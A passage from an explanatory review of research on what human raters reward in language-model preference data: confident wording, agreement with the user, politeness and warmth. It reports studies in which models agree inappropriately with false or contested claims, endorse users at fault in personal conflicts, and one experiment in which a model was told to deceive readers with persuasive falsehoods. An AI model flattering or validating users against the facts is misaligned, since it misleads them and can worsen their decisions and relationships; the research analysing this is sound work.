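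Price and Stone explain this with a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Their later experiments support the explanation. The advisers' confidence influenced how knowledgeable the advisers seemed to students and, in the third experiment, how many correct judgements students thought the advisers had made. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers made a similar mistake when they overlooked errors in assertive answers.

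*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* argues that the heuristic should have most influence on matters of judgement, where arguments are hard to formulate. When a question has a demonstrable answer, someone who knows it can sometimes persuade others without sounding confident. But it would be risky to rely on this, because the crowdworkers missed misrepresentations that they could have found by rereading the prompt.

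*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers could also appear more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if this lowered their average confidence. A model might benefit in the same way over a long conversation, but a rater comparing two answers to a single question sees too little of each model to notice the variation.

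### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated speakers' doubt about their own judgement from uncertainty about the event itself, in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. "I'm not sure, but the Cubs will win" expresses that doubt, whereas "The Cubs have a 57% chance of winning" can be a confident statement about an uncertain event.

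In several of the studies described in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), people predicted the results of that day's baseball or basketball games after reading advice based on betting markets. The advice was always good, but the researchers varied its wording. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

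Advisers got lower ratings when they said "I am not sure but", but generally not when they gave uncertain advice. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post that quotes the results at length, reports that people rated both "a 57% chance" and "about a 57% chance" more highly than a flat prediction that the team would win. They were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice. About 83% of participants chose an adviser who gave an approximate chance over one who gave a flat prediction.

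These results are easier to explain by a dislike of speakers who doubt themselves than by a general preference for certainty, since people with that preference should have rated the flat prediction highest. However, participants also rated "will probably win" below "will win", which fits this explanation less well because "probably" describes the game, not the adviser. They did not mind advice that one team was "more likely" to win, although that means much the same thing. The exact phrase evidently matters, so a model's developer can't assume that all hedges have the same effect.

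Price and Stone's students seem to have wanted more certainty than these participants did. Part of the difference may be that both advisers in the stock experiments gave probabilities, so the choice was between moderate and extreme numbers. Gaertig and Simmons found that uncertain advice became more attractive, relative to certain advice, as the stated probability rose. People can like a high probability without wanting the adviser to claim certainty.

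Sports forecasts also differ from most questions people ask a chatbot, because nobody can know the answer in advance. An adviser who gives a team a 57% chance of winning may seem well informed, while one who is 57% sure of the capital of Mauritania would only reveal ignorance. Rude (2023), in a talk on expert forecasts, predicted that single-number forecasts would be more credible than ranges when the uncertainty concerned something knowable, and less credible when it concerned chance.

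In later studies of numerical estimates, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that adding a range, such as a low and a high figure, made people at least slightly more likely to adopt an adviser's forecast over their own in all but one study. A developer could therefore have a model express uncertainty through ranges or probabilities instead of "I'm not sure". Zhou and colleagues mostly tested hedges that expressed self-doubt, so their results don't show whether raters would penalise ranges or probabilities.

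### Newer experiments with chatbots

Experiments from 2025 support the older finding that hedges make people trust an answer less. When researchers varied the uncertainty wording in a model's explanations, people had the least confidence in answers with low-confidence wording, more with medium-confidence wording, and the most with high-confidence wording (UC Irvine, 2025). Longer explanations also raised people's confidence, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. A fair test of hedging should therefore keep both content and length constant.

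These experiments usually measure trust rather than which of two answers a rater would choose, and the two measures can give different results. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes expressed uncertainty as a way to reduce overreliance on AI. Lower trust in a doubtful answer serves that purpose, and a user might still appreciate the warning. But if raters reject the answer because of the warning, training will discourage the model from giving such warnings.

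In an experiment at Aalborg University, 24 participants rated a chatbot's confident answers as more credible overall and more often made it their main source of information when it sounded sure. But some lost trust when it was too assertive, and some thought "I'm not sure" sounded honest. The sample is too small to estimate how common each reaction is among raters.

People may not notice mild hedges. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice, participants described chatbots as confident whether the wording was confident or tentative. One tentative answer was that a symptom was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", while a confident one was that heartburn is never dangerous. The answers concern different complaints, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. Still, the finding is consistent with the gap between "I believe it's" and "I'm not sure, maybe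 it's" in the Marvin game.

Confidence may also help explain why language models can persuade people better than humans can. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), humans and language models tried to steer quiz-takers towards particular answers, and the humans hedged about 40% more often. The researchers, citing Price and Stone, suggest that quiz-takers trusted the models' more emphatic style. They did not vary hedging separately, so other differences between human and model advice could have contributed. They note that confidence may backfire when a model argues for an answer that the quiz-taker knows is wrong.

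The effect may also depend on language. Zhou and colleagues studied only English and recruited only people in the United States. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that GPT-4o's wording varied with linguistic norms. Hedges made up 59% of its certainty markers in Japanese, while strengtheners made up 80% in Mandarin and 42% in English. The study also reports overreliance across languages, but a phrase that sounds evasive in one language may be ordinary politeness in another.

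Controlled evidence is still scarce. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three studies of expressed confidence, with an average of 151 participants. *U-Lens* (2026) describes a difficulty that short answers don't capture, which is that users of a long response must work out which uncertain parts matter for their task and what to do about them. Zhou and colleagues' phrase counts don't distinguish between "I'm not sure" at the start of a long answer, which casts doubt on everything after it, and the same words beside one doubtful date, which cast doubt only on that date.

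## Agreement with the user

Judging whether an answer agrees with the user requires knowing what the user said, whereas a reader can usually tell how sure an answer sounds from the answer alone. Agreement is a fault when the user is wrong, but endorsing a correct claim is part of a good answer. A high win rate for agreeing answers therefore doesn't establish that raters reward flattery.

### Agreement in Anthropic's helpfulness data

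Sharma and colleagues tried to separate agreement from other qualities in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature has a value φ, which is +1 if answer A shows it more, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if the two are alike. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices. It is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score difference Δ built up from the labelled features:

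Δ = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each α is the amount that one feature adds to an answer's score when the two answers are alike in every other feature.

The fitted model predicted 71.3% of raters' choices in pairs it had not seen, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The features that Movva and colleagues derived automatically accounted for far less of raters' choices in HH-RLHF. One likely reason is that Sharma and colleagues' list includes broad qualities such as relevance and informativeness as well as style.

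A single feature changed the probability of a choice by at most about six percentage points. A move from 50% to 56% corresponds to an α of 0.24, slightly more than the 0.20 for "Great question!" in the earlier example. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though authoritative wording sometimes predicted choices better when the researchers refitted the model on different subsets of the data or left out one feature at a time. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

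The estimate for agreement is less precise than it appears in this ranking. GPT-4 answered two questions about agreement, one on beliefs the user stated and one on beliefs the user implied. The statistical model could not reliably separate their effects, so Sharma and colleagues report the combined effect. This gives agreement an advantage in the ranking over features measured by one question.

However, the model also pulls its estimates toward zero, because it is Bayesian and combines the data with a starting assumption that every effect is very close to zero. By a rough calculation, this lowers the estimated α by about 0.05 for a feature that differs in half the pairs, but by about 0.27 for one that differs in a tenth of them. Findeis and colleagues found differences in agreement in 11% of pairs or fewer in three other datasets. If such differences are as rare in HH-RLHF, the true effect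 of agreement could be well above the estimate.

The wording of the questions matters more. GPT-4 had to pick the answer that agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so the feature combines agreement that serves the user with agreement that endorses a mistake. For example, if a user says they hate horror films and asks for a recommendation, an answer that suggests a comedy matches their preferences, and a rater who chooses it is rewarding a helpful answer.

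The regression also assumes that agreement has the same effect on raters' preferences whether the user is right or wrong. An answer that endorses a false belief gains the α for agreement and loses the α for truthfulness, and the two add up. If raters like agreement when they are right and dislike it when they are wrong, the α for agreement will be an average of the two effects.

### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

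Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment on false beliefs alone. They used 266 misconceptions, taking roughly half from a benchmark of common falsehoods and a podcast about health fads and generating the rest with GPT-4. In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. Of the two answers compared, one corrects the user and explains the error, while the other argues that the user is right. To make the false answers convincing, the researchers instructed a model to deceive the reader, sampled 4,096 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers chose between the two answers for each misconception, making 1,330 comparisons.

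The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability that Claude 2 assigned to the claim being true. Claude 2 gave 76% of the claims less than a 1% chance, so only the hardest groups contain claims that it rated as at all plausible. These include the claims that the sun looks yellow from space and that a probability density can never exceed one. The hardest group also includes the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking, which is hard to call simply false. The researchers acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true, and a worker who sided with the user on a true claim made no mistake.

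Two figures from this experiment come from Claude 2's reward model, not from people. The reward model scored the false answer above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95% of the misconceptions, and above a full correction for 45% of the hardest ones. The crowdworkers never saw the bare corrections, so the 95% can't be compared with their preferences. Many people might also prefer a well-argued paragraph to a one-line denial.

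The experiment is weak evidence that raters enjoy agreement, because the workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves and the researchers had told them not to check facts elsewhere. A worker who chose the false answer probably found it convincing, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overlooked errors in assertive answers. The effect on training would be the same in either case, since the reward model would learn from an example in which the rater preferred an answer that endorsed a false claim.

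More votes per pair would help only with the easier claims. If five independent workers each choose the correction 70% of the time, the majority chooses it 84% of the time. If each chooses it 40% of the time, the majority does so only 32% of the time, so extra votes make the label worse.

### Asking first whether the user was right

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta have since sorted raters' choices by whether the user deserved agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they count agreement as sycophantic only when the answer should have corrected or questioned what the user said.

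In one example, a tenant's landlord ignored black mould for six months while the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to destroy the landlord's ratings by posting fake reviews from multiple accounts. A good answer can agree that the anger makes sense and that warning other tenants is legitimate, but it should object to the fake reviews.

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 comparisons from each of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then placed each answer on a seven-point agreeability scale, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. Softer challenges, clarifying questions, neutral replies, omissions and implicit validation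 fall in between.

Their main measure is the win–loss margin:

margin = P(chosen answer is more agreeable) − P(chosen answer is less agreeable)

A margin of zero means that agreeability gave an answer no net advantage.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
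| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, and including them makes the margins understate raters' preferences. Among the remaining pairs, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52.5% of the time in Community Alignment. A reward model that matched these rates exactly would score the more agreeable answer about 0.36 higher in the first two datasets and 0.10 higher in the third.

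The HH-RLHF figure of 0.36 is somewhat larger than the biggest effect in Sharma and colleagues' regression. This is to be expected because Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not hold politeness, length or any other feature constant, so part of the advantage may come from qualities that accompany agreement. Their grader also detected differences in 48% of Arena pairs, compared with 11% for the annotator that Findeis and colleagues used. The grader found more because it scored degrees of agreement and covered only conversations in which the user had claimed something.

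The margins change a great deal with the kind of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, raters' preference for agreement nearly disappears when a moral or interpersonal claim is invalid, as one would hope. This contradicts the regression's assumption that agreement always has the same value. In Arena, by contrast, voters favored agreeing answers by the largest margin where the grader considered agreement unwarranted.

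The published results cover only slices with more than 100 comparisons. In a slice just over that threshold, sampling error could move the margin by about 14 points in either direction. With that much error, the +23.4% in Arena would still be positive, but the +3.4% and −2.3% might not differ from zero.

The average in Community Alignment is small partly because opposite preferences cancel out. Among its American raters, more agreeable answers had a margin of +10.1% when the user made an invalid factual claim, but −14.2% when the user made a contested claim about themselves. These raters apparently disliked answers that supported users' doubtful views of themselves, but did not object to agreement in general. The researchers split each rater's choice among four answers into three pairs, so these figures rest on fewer independent decisions than pairs.

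The preference for agreement also varies with the user's attitude. The grader labelled users as having low openness if they were defensive or signalled that they wanted validation. In Arena, agreement with valid claims had a margin of +21.8% among these users and +13.4% among users who invited criticism. The margin fell to −3.5% when users who invited criticism had made an invalid claim. People who come to a chatbot wanting support seem to vote for answers that provide it, though some who ask for correction vote for answers that correct them.

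Higher stakes did not consistently reduce raters' preference for agreement. From low to high stakes, the margin for agreement fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF but rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Arena. High-stakes claims may also differ from low-stakes ones in topic, so the stakes themselves may not explain these changes.

### How reliable the grader is

All of this depends on a language model grader's judgement of who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this grader against 299 answers that three of the researchers had labelled for inappropriate agreement. It matched the majority label 92% of the time. It flagged all 131 answers that the majority considered inappropriate, but also 24 of the 168 that the majority had cleared. For another 99 answers, five experts settled the labels by discussion, and the grader matched 93% of them.

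These rates are high, but in the 299-answer test the researchers discussed conflicting cases before finalising their labels. The results therefore measure agreement with the group's labels after discussion, and can't establish how often people judging separately would agree with one another or with the grader.

Changing the grader gave less reassuring results. The researchers had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade many of the same Arena and HH-RLHF pairs as the default grader. Any two of the three graders gave the same verdict 71% to 78% of the time on whether an individual answer agreed inappropriately, but only 54% to 61% of the time on which of two answers was more agreeable, or whether they tied. The default grader flagged 42% of answers for inappropriate agreement, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 31%.

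The overall margins were more consistent across graders than the individual labels. With each of the three graders, the margin was between 7% and 11% in HH-RLHF and Arena, and between 1.5% and 3.4% in Community Alignment. Averages over thousands of pairs can stay stable even when single labels are unreliable, provided the errors have little to do with which answer the rater chose. The slices are more vulnerable to labeling errors because they contain fewer pairs and depend on how the grader labeled the claim as well as the answers.

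The results for the moral slices are the most open to doubt. Reference works can settle whether a factual claim is invalid, but the grader's label for a claim about a quarrel between friends is itself a moral judgement. An Arena voter who chose the validating answer may have thought the user was right. The average Arena conversation in the sample also contained 2.5 claims, and the researchers classified each conversation by its least valid claim. A voter could therefore have chosen an answer because it agreed with the user's sound points, even though another claim made the conversation count as invalid.

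### Rare disagreements with a clear winner

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement. Part of their evidence is a count of how often only one answer in a pair was flagged for inappropriate agreement. In Arena, it was the chosen answer in 10.9% of pairs and the rejected answer in 8.8%. The figures were 8.8% and 6.4% in HH-RLHF, and 6.6% and 6.5% in Community Alignment. The chosen answer was flagged more often in all three datasets, but by less than 2.5 percentage points.

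These differences are small mainly because the two answers usually had the same flag. When only one of them agreed inappropriately, that answer won about 55% of the time in Arena and 58% in HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF rate is almost as high as the 59% win rate for the more agreeable answer in general. A reward model that matched these choices exactly would score the inappropriately agreeing answer about 0.21 higher than the other in Arena, 0.32 higher in HH-RLHF, and almost the same in Community Alignment.

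Raters in two of the three datasets leaned towards unwarranted agreement, by roughly as much as the earlier example assumed for a compliment. The comparisons that show this make up less than a fifth of each dataset, which gives the reward model less to learn from but does not reduce the bonus that an exact reward model would assign. The result is less certain because the grader tends to flag too much. Some flagged answers may have been acceptable, and raters may have chosen them for good reason.

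Raters reacted more strongly to unwarranted disagreement than to unwarranted agreement. When only one answer wrongly challenged a valid claim, it lost about 74% of the time in Arena, 59% in HH-RLHF and 61% in Community Alignment. An exact reward model trained on the Arena votes would subtract about 1.05 from such an answer's score, five times what it would add for unwarranted agreement. The voters had good reason to reject these answers, because the user was right. But training on such choices strongly discourages a model from contradicting people, and the model must still learn when a contradiction is justified.

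### How warranted agreement could become a habit

Sharma and colleagues' regression separates agreement from other qualities of the answer, but doesn't account for whether the agreement was warranted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' slices account for this, but don't isolate agreement from those other qualities. Both analyses show a moderate reward for agreement in HH-RLHF, and together they make it likely that much of this reward is for agreeing with users who were right or whose claims were debatable. Neither provides good evidence that raters value agreement with claims they know to be false.

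This doesn't make the data safe to train on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset with many valid claims may reward validation for the right reason and still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

Suppose that users are right in 80% of comparisons, and that raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time when the user is right and 40% of the time when the user is wrong. An exact reward model would add 0.41 for agreeing with a user who is right and subtract 0.41 for agreeing with one who is wrong. A reward model that can't distinguish the two cases can learn only the overall rate, which is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. It therefore adds 0.24 for agreement in every comparison, including those where the user is wrong and raters usually chose the other answer.

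In this example, the raters behave sensibly and the sycophancy comes entirely from reward-model error. A reward model with more world knowledge would make this error less often, because it would detect more of the false claims. The error would persist on questions where the reward model's knowledge is no better than the user's, and users may well need correcting most on those questions.

The researchers suggest preventing this by auditing and rebalancing the data before training. If users were right in exactly half the comparisons in the example, the overall rate would be 50% and the bonus would vanish. However, rebalancing does not teach the reward model to tell sound claims from mistaken ones, so the model would not favour agreement even with users who are right.

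Nobody has shown that real reward models make this error to this extent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined raters' choices but did not train a model on them. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Movva and colleagues, in which reversing up to 1,000 votes on refusals greatly changed how a reward model scored refusals on new questions. This makes it plausible that a pattern in a small part of the data can spread, but the experiment concerned refusal rather than agreement.

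Current models differ so much in sycophancy that raters' preferences can't be the only influence on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with false, contested or distorted claims. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. The four Claude models had the lowest rates, although another Claude model had written the messages, which may have given them an advantage. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the average rate by seven percentage points. No training took place between the two conditions, so new preference comparisons can't explain the increase, though earlier training may have made the models sensitive to such profiles.

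### When people ask about their own conflicts

Raters in comparison datasets mostly judge answers they will never act on. People have a stronger reason to want agreement when the advice is about their own quarrel with a friend or relative. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such advice in three experiments with 2,405 participants.

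In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from a Reddit forum where readers judge who was wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed the person's actions or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour.

Participants preferred the endorsing replies. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the ratings for the first and third experiments. In both, participants rated the quality of endorsing replies 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They also trusted its competence 6% to 8% more and its morality and integrity 6% to 9% more.

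Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so these ratings are not choices between two answers, but the live-chat ratings can be roughly converted into a win rate. The endorsing group rated quality 0.46 points higher than the critical group on a seven-point scale, and the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random participant from the endorsing group would give a higher rating than one from the critical group about 59% of the time. This is close to the win rates for agreement in HH-RLHF and Arena, but the match may be a coincidence, because someone who sees both replies side by side might judge them differently.

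The researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and the other to treat them as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. A 9% difference in quality seems modest for such a stark contrast. A reply that sympathised with the participant and also explained the other person's side might have scored higher than either chatbot's replies. Because neither chatbot was neutral, the study can't show how much of the difference came from participants liking endorsement and how much from their disliking condemnation. A dislike of condemnation would fit the Arena voters' strong reaction to unwarranted pushback.

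The researchers also did not establish whether the participants in the live chats had been wrong. They asked for conflicts resembling four ambiguous situations, such as excluding someone or interfering in another person's affairs, so some participants may have deserved support. The two experiments with Reddit conflicts are better evidence about unwarranted agreement because the forum had judged the person to be at fault, but their participants only imagined themselves in the conflict.

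The preference appears to work against users' interests. Cheng and colleagues report that, in the live chats, people who talked to the endorsing chatbot were afterwards 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A rater scoring the conversation straight after it ended could not account for later damage to a friendship.

Participants also did not seem to recognise the endorsement as flattery. Some described the endorsing chatbot as objective, fair or free from bias, about as often as participants who had talked to the critical one described it that way. In the 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that preferences may change once sycophancy becomes visible, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

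Their first experiment suggests that endorsement can have less effect when the tone is already warm. The researchers wrote each reply in two styles, one neutral and machine-like and the other casual and intimate, like a message from a close friend. The regression estimates imply that, compared with neutral criticism, neutral endorsement raised trust in the model's morality by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 7, warm criticism by 0.41, and warm endorsement by 0.39. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that siding with the user did not increase moral trust further once a reply was friendly. Endorsement also raised people's desire to return to the model by only about 0.26 points when the tone was warm, compared with 0.83 when it was neutral.

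## Politeness, compliments and warmth

In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' first experiment on advice, people trusted a model's morality more when it criticised them warmly than when it criticised them neutrally. Courtesy can therefore help a reply that doesn't agree with the user. But raters who trust a warm answer may still choose a different one, and studies have found conflicting results on whether courtesy makes raters more likely to choose an answer.

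### Building rapport and reducing imposition

In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) classify polite wording as positive or negative, a distinction the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson drew in 1987. Positive politeness uses compliments and expressions of interest to build rapport and meet people's wish for approval. Negative politeness uses softening, indirectness and apology to reduce imposition and respect people's wish to be left free to decide. Both concepts draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image that people want to keep up in front of others.

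"Great question!" is positive politeness. "You may want to consider" is negative politeness, because it leaves the user free to ignore the advice. "I apologize" is also negative politeness when it acknowledges that the model has inconvenienced the user. "I'm sorry to hear that" builds rapport by offering sympathy, and "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" softens a refusal. Counting the word "sorry" in chosen and rejected answers therefore mixes apologies, sympathy and softened refusals.

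Softened advice also overlaps with hedging. Someone who is certain that a friend needs a doctor may still say "you might want to see a doctor" out of deference. Raters could dislike "I'm not sure" before a fact and still like "you might want to" before a recommendation.

### Sympathy and softened advice

When giving personal advice, language models validate feelings and use indirect language far more often than people do. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 3,027 personal-advice questions to eight models and used GPT-4o to check each answer for indirect language and for emotional validation, meaning reassurance or empathy without critique. On average, the models validated the user's feelings in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for human advisers, and used indirect language in 87%, compared with 20%. "Might help" appeared in 18% of the models' answers and a form of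 "sorry to hear" in 9%. For GPT-4o alone, those figures were 37% and 15%.

GPT-4o also checked for two behaviours that concern substance more than wording. One was indirect action, where an answer suggests only coping or reflection, such as deep breathing, and nothing that would change the user's situation. The other was accepting the user's framing when it should be questioned. Models did both more often than people, but the gaps were smaller, at 36 and 30 percentage points.

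The researchers tested whether raters reward these behaviours by comparing preferred and dispreferred answers to 1,404 personal-advice queries from three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language, but did not differ significantly in indirect action or in accepting the user's framing. The researchers published the rates as a chart without exact figures, so the size of these differences is hard to compare with that of the preferences for confidence or agreement.

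AI generated the preference labels for the 99 queries from UltraFeedback. PRISM supplied 946 queries, and its participants scored the answers themselves. The remaining 359 came from LMSys, the group that started Chatbot Arena. The origin of their labels is less clear, because Arena visitors voted on the comparisons that LMSys published, but *Social Sycophancy* cites a different LMSys release. The result mainly describes PRISM's participants, and AI labels make up too small a share to account for much of it.

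The researchers' example shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of validation. A user who hates winter asks how to get through it, and only the preferred answer begins by acknowledging the feeling ("I understand that you hate winter"). But that answer also puts its tips under bold headings and explains that exercise lifts the mood, while a rejected answer runs its tips together in a paragraph. The participant may have preferred that answer for its layout or its explanation.

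The two behaviours that were more common in preferred answers are also the two that models overuse most. This would fit with raters' taste shaping the models, though four behaviours are too few to establish a pattern. Raters' taste also doesn't easily explain why models accept the user's framing so often, because preferred answers did so no more than the others. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, still concludes that preference datasets reward this kind of sycophancy. It adds that indirectness is considered polite in some cultures, so a rater who rewards it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

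There is also evidence that models acquire these habits before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the ELEPHANT test on three open models at each stage of training. Average scores for validation, indirectness and accepted framing rose from 41–53% in the base models to 74–84% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then raised the score by four points in one model and lowered it slightly in the other two.

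### Compassion when reasoning is held constant

*Social Sycophancy* compared preferred and dispreferred answers without adjusting for their other qualities. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) adjusted for some of these qualities in 7,960 English conversations from PRISM. In each conversation, a participant scored two to four opening answers on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Perspective API, a Google text classifier, estimated the probability that each answer showed qualities such as compassion or respect.

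One regression predicted which answer got the highest score, and another predicted the logarithm of the score. Both accounted for differences between the 21 models that wrote the answers. The table shows the effect of raising the probability of each quality from zero to one while holding the others constant, with the range of plausible values in brackets.

| Quality of the answer | Effect on the log-odds of the top score | Effect on the log of the slider score |
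|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.19) | 1.22 (1.15 to 1.29) |
| Curiosity | 0.32 (0.18 to 0.47) | −0.16 (−0.23 to −0.09) |
| Compassion | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.03) | 0.18 (0.11 to 0.24) |
| Respect | −0.10 (−0.33 to 0.14) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.05) |
| Personal story | −0.44 (−0.60 to −0.29) | −0.65 (−0.72 to −0.58) |

Reasoning and nuance share a row because the classifier's scores for them were highly correlated, at about 0.9. Together they predict a top score far more strongly than any form of courtesy does. When their combined value rises by 0.1 on a zero-to-one scale, an answer's odds of getting the top score rise by about 11%. Kyrychenko and colleagues report 18%, but they divide the effect of a full one-point change by ten, which overstates the effect of a small step because changes in odds compound.

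Compassion had no clear effect on which answer ranked first, though it raised the slider score by about 19% over the full range. The first result matters more for training, because a Bradley-Terry reward model learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. The higher slider scores may partly reflect differences between users. Compassionate prompts received more compassionate answers, and if people who write such prompts also score generously, they raise the scores of all the answers in their conversations without favoring any one of them. The regression accounts for differences between conversations but may not remove them entirely.

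Curiosity (asking follow-up or clarifying questions) made an answer more likely to come top but lowered its slider score. One possible reason is that taking logarithms gives extra weight to very low scores. If a clarifying question usually pleases people but sometimes gets a score near zero from someone who just wanted an answer, curious answers could win more often and still have a lower average. Curious answers won more often mainly in conversations with no assigned theme, where the coefficient was 0.51. The coefficient was close to zero when participants had chosen to discuss their values.

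Respect, the quality closest to politeness, made no clear difference overall, but Findeis and colleagues found that the politer answer won about 63% of the relevant PRISM pairs. The politer answers may also have been better reasoned, in which case controlling for reasoning would remove much of their apparent advantage. The same could be true of the validation that *Social Sycophancy* found in preferred answers. But that study covered only requests for personal advice, where people are more likely to want sympathy, so its finding could be right even if respect makes no clear difference overall.

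### Friendly and enthusiastic tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured how human an answer sounds. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to calculate how probable a text is with "He said" or "She said" in front of it, compared with "It said". "Hello!" scores high and computer code scores low. Only the first 300 characters of an answer are scored, so a friendly opener can make up a large part of the scored text.

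Across five preference datasets with more than 400,000 examples, including the AI-labelled UltraFeedback, preferred answers sounded slightly less human. The difference was largest in PRISM, at about 4%. (The paper prints the two PRISM averages in the wrong order, but both its calculation and its conclusion have the preferred answers scoring lower.) For greetings in PRISM, preferred answers sounded 3% more human, but that difference was not statistically significant.

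Sounding human and being courteous are different qualities. The measure of how human a text sounds has a correlation of only 0.45 with a similar measure of warmth, and one of its strongest markers is the word "I", which also appears in refusals and expressions of doubt. In a published Chatbot Arena example, a Llama model answers a programming question by opening with "No problem, I can help you with that!", while an early Claude model goes straight to a list of methods. The voter may have preferred Claude's answer for its content, regardless of what they thought of the Llama model's pleasantry.

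LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, found the opposite for enthusiasm. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, it used a Gemini model to classify the tone of each chatbot reply on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic and encouraging, and "neutral" meant calm and factual. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. A reward model that matched this rate exactly would score the very positive reply about 0.58 higher, almost three times the bonus for "Great question!" in the earlier example.

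That figure is a raw win rate, so it includes every other advantage that enthusiastic replies had. Arena also fitted a regression that accounted for tone, emojis, length and formatting. The adjustment lowered the ranking of expressive models such as Grok-3 and raised that of the more restrained Claude 3.7. Positive tone still had a strong effect in a second version that left out formatting, but that is a weaker test because formatting could explain some of the effect. Arena acknowledges that positive tone may simply accompany better answers. Newer models were also more expressive, so their greater ability may explain some of the raw wins.

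Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, so voters were not only rewarding kindness. Arena suggests that this comes from users who ask for insults, with requests such as "Roast me". Neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative, so some voters may prefer an expressive reply to a flat one, whether or not it is polite.

This may explain why Arena voters appeared indifferent to politeness in Findeis and colleagues' analysis but favoured enthusiasm here. A reply can be enthusiastic without being polite, and even a refusal can be very polite. The conflict with *HUMT DUMT*, which also used Arena votes, may have a similar explanation, since an answer can praise a recipe with exclamation marks and never use the word "I". The *HUMT DUMT* examples also come from much older models, some of which opened with pleasantries before answering.

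### Comparisons closer to an experiment

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky also tested tone more directly by training a Llama 3 model to sound less human. They applied DPO to 500 comparisons in which the preferred answer sounded less human. They then paired the original and retrained models' answers to 500 prompts where the retrained model sounded noticeably less human. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority vote.

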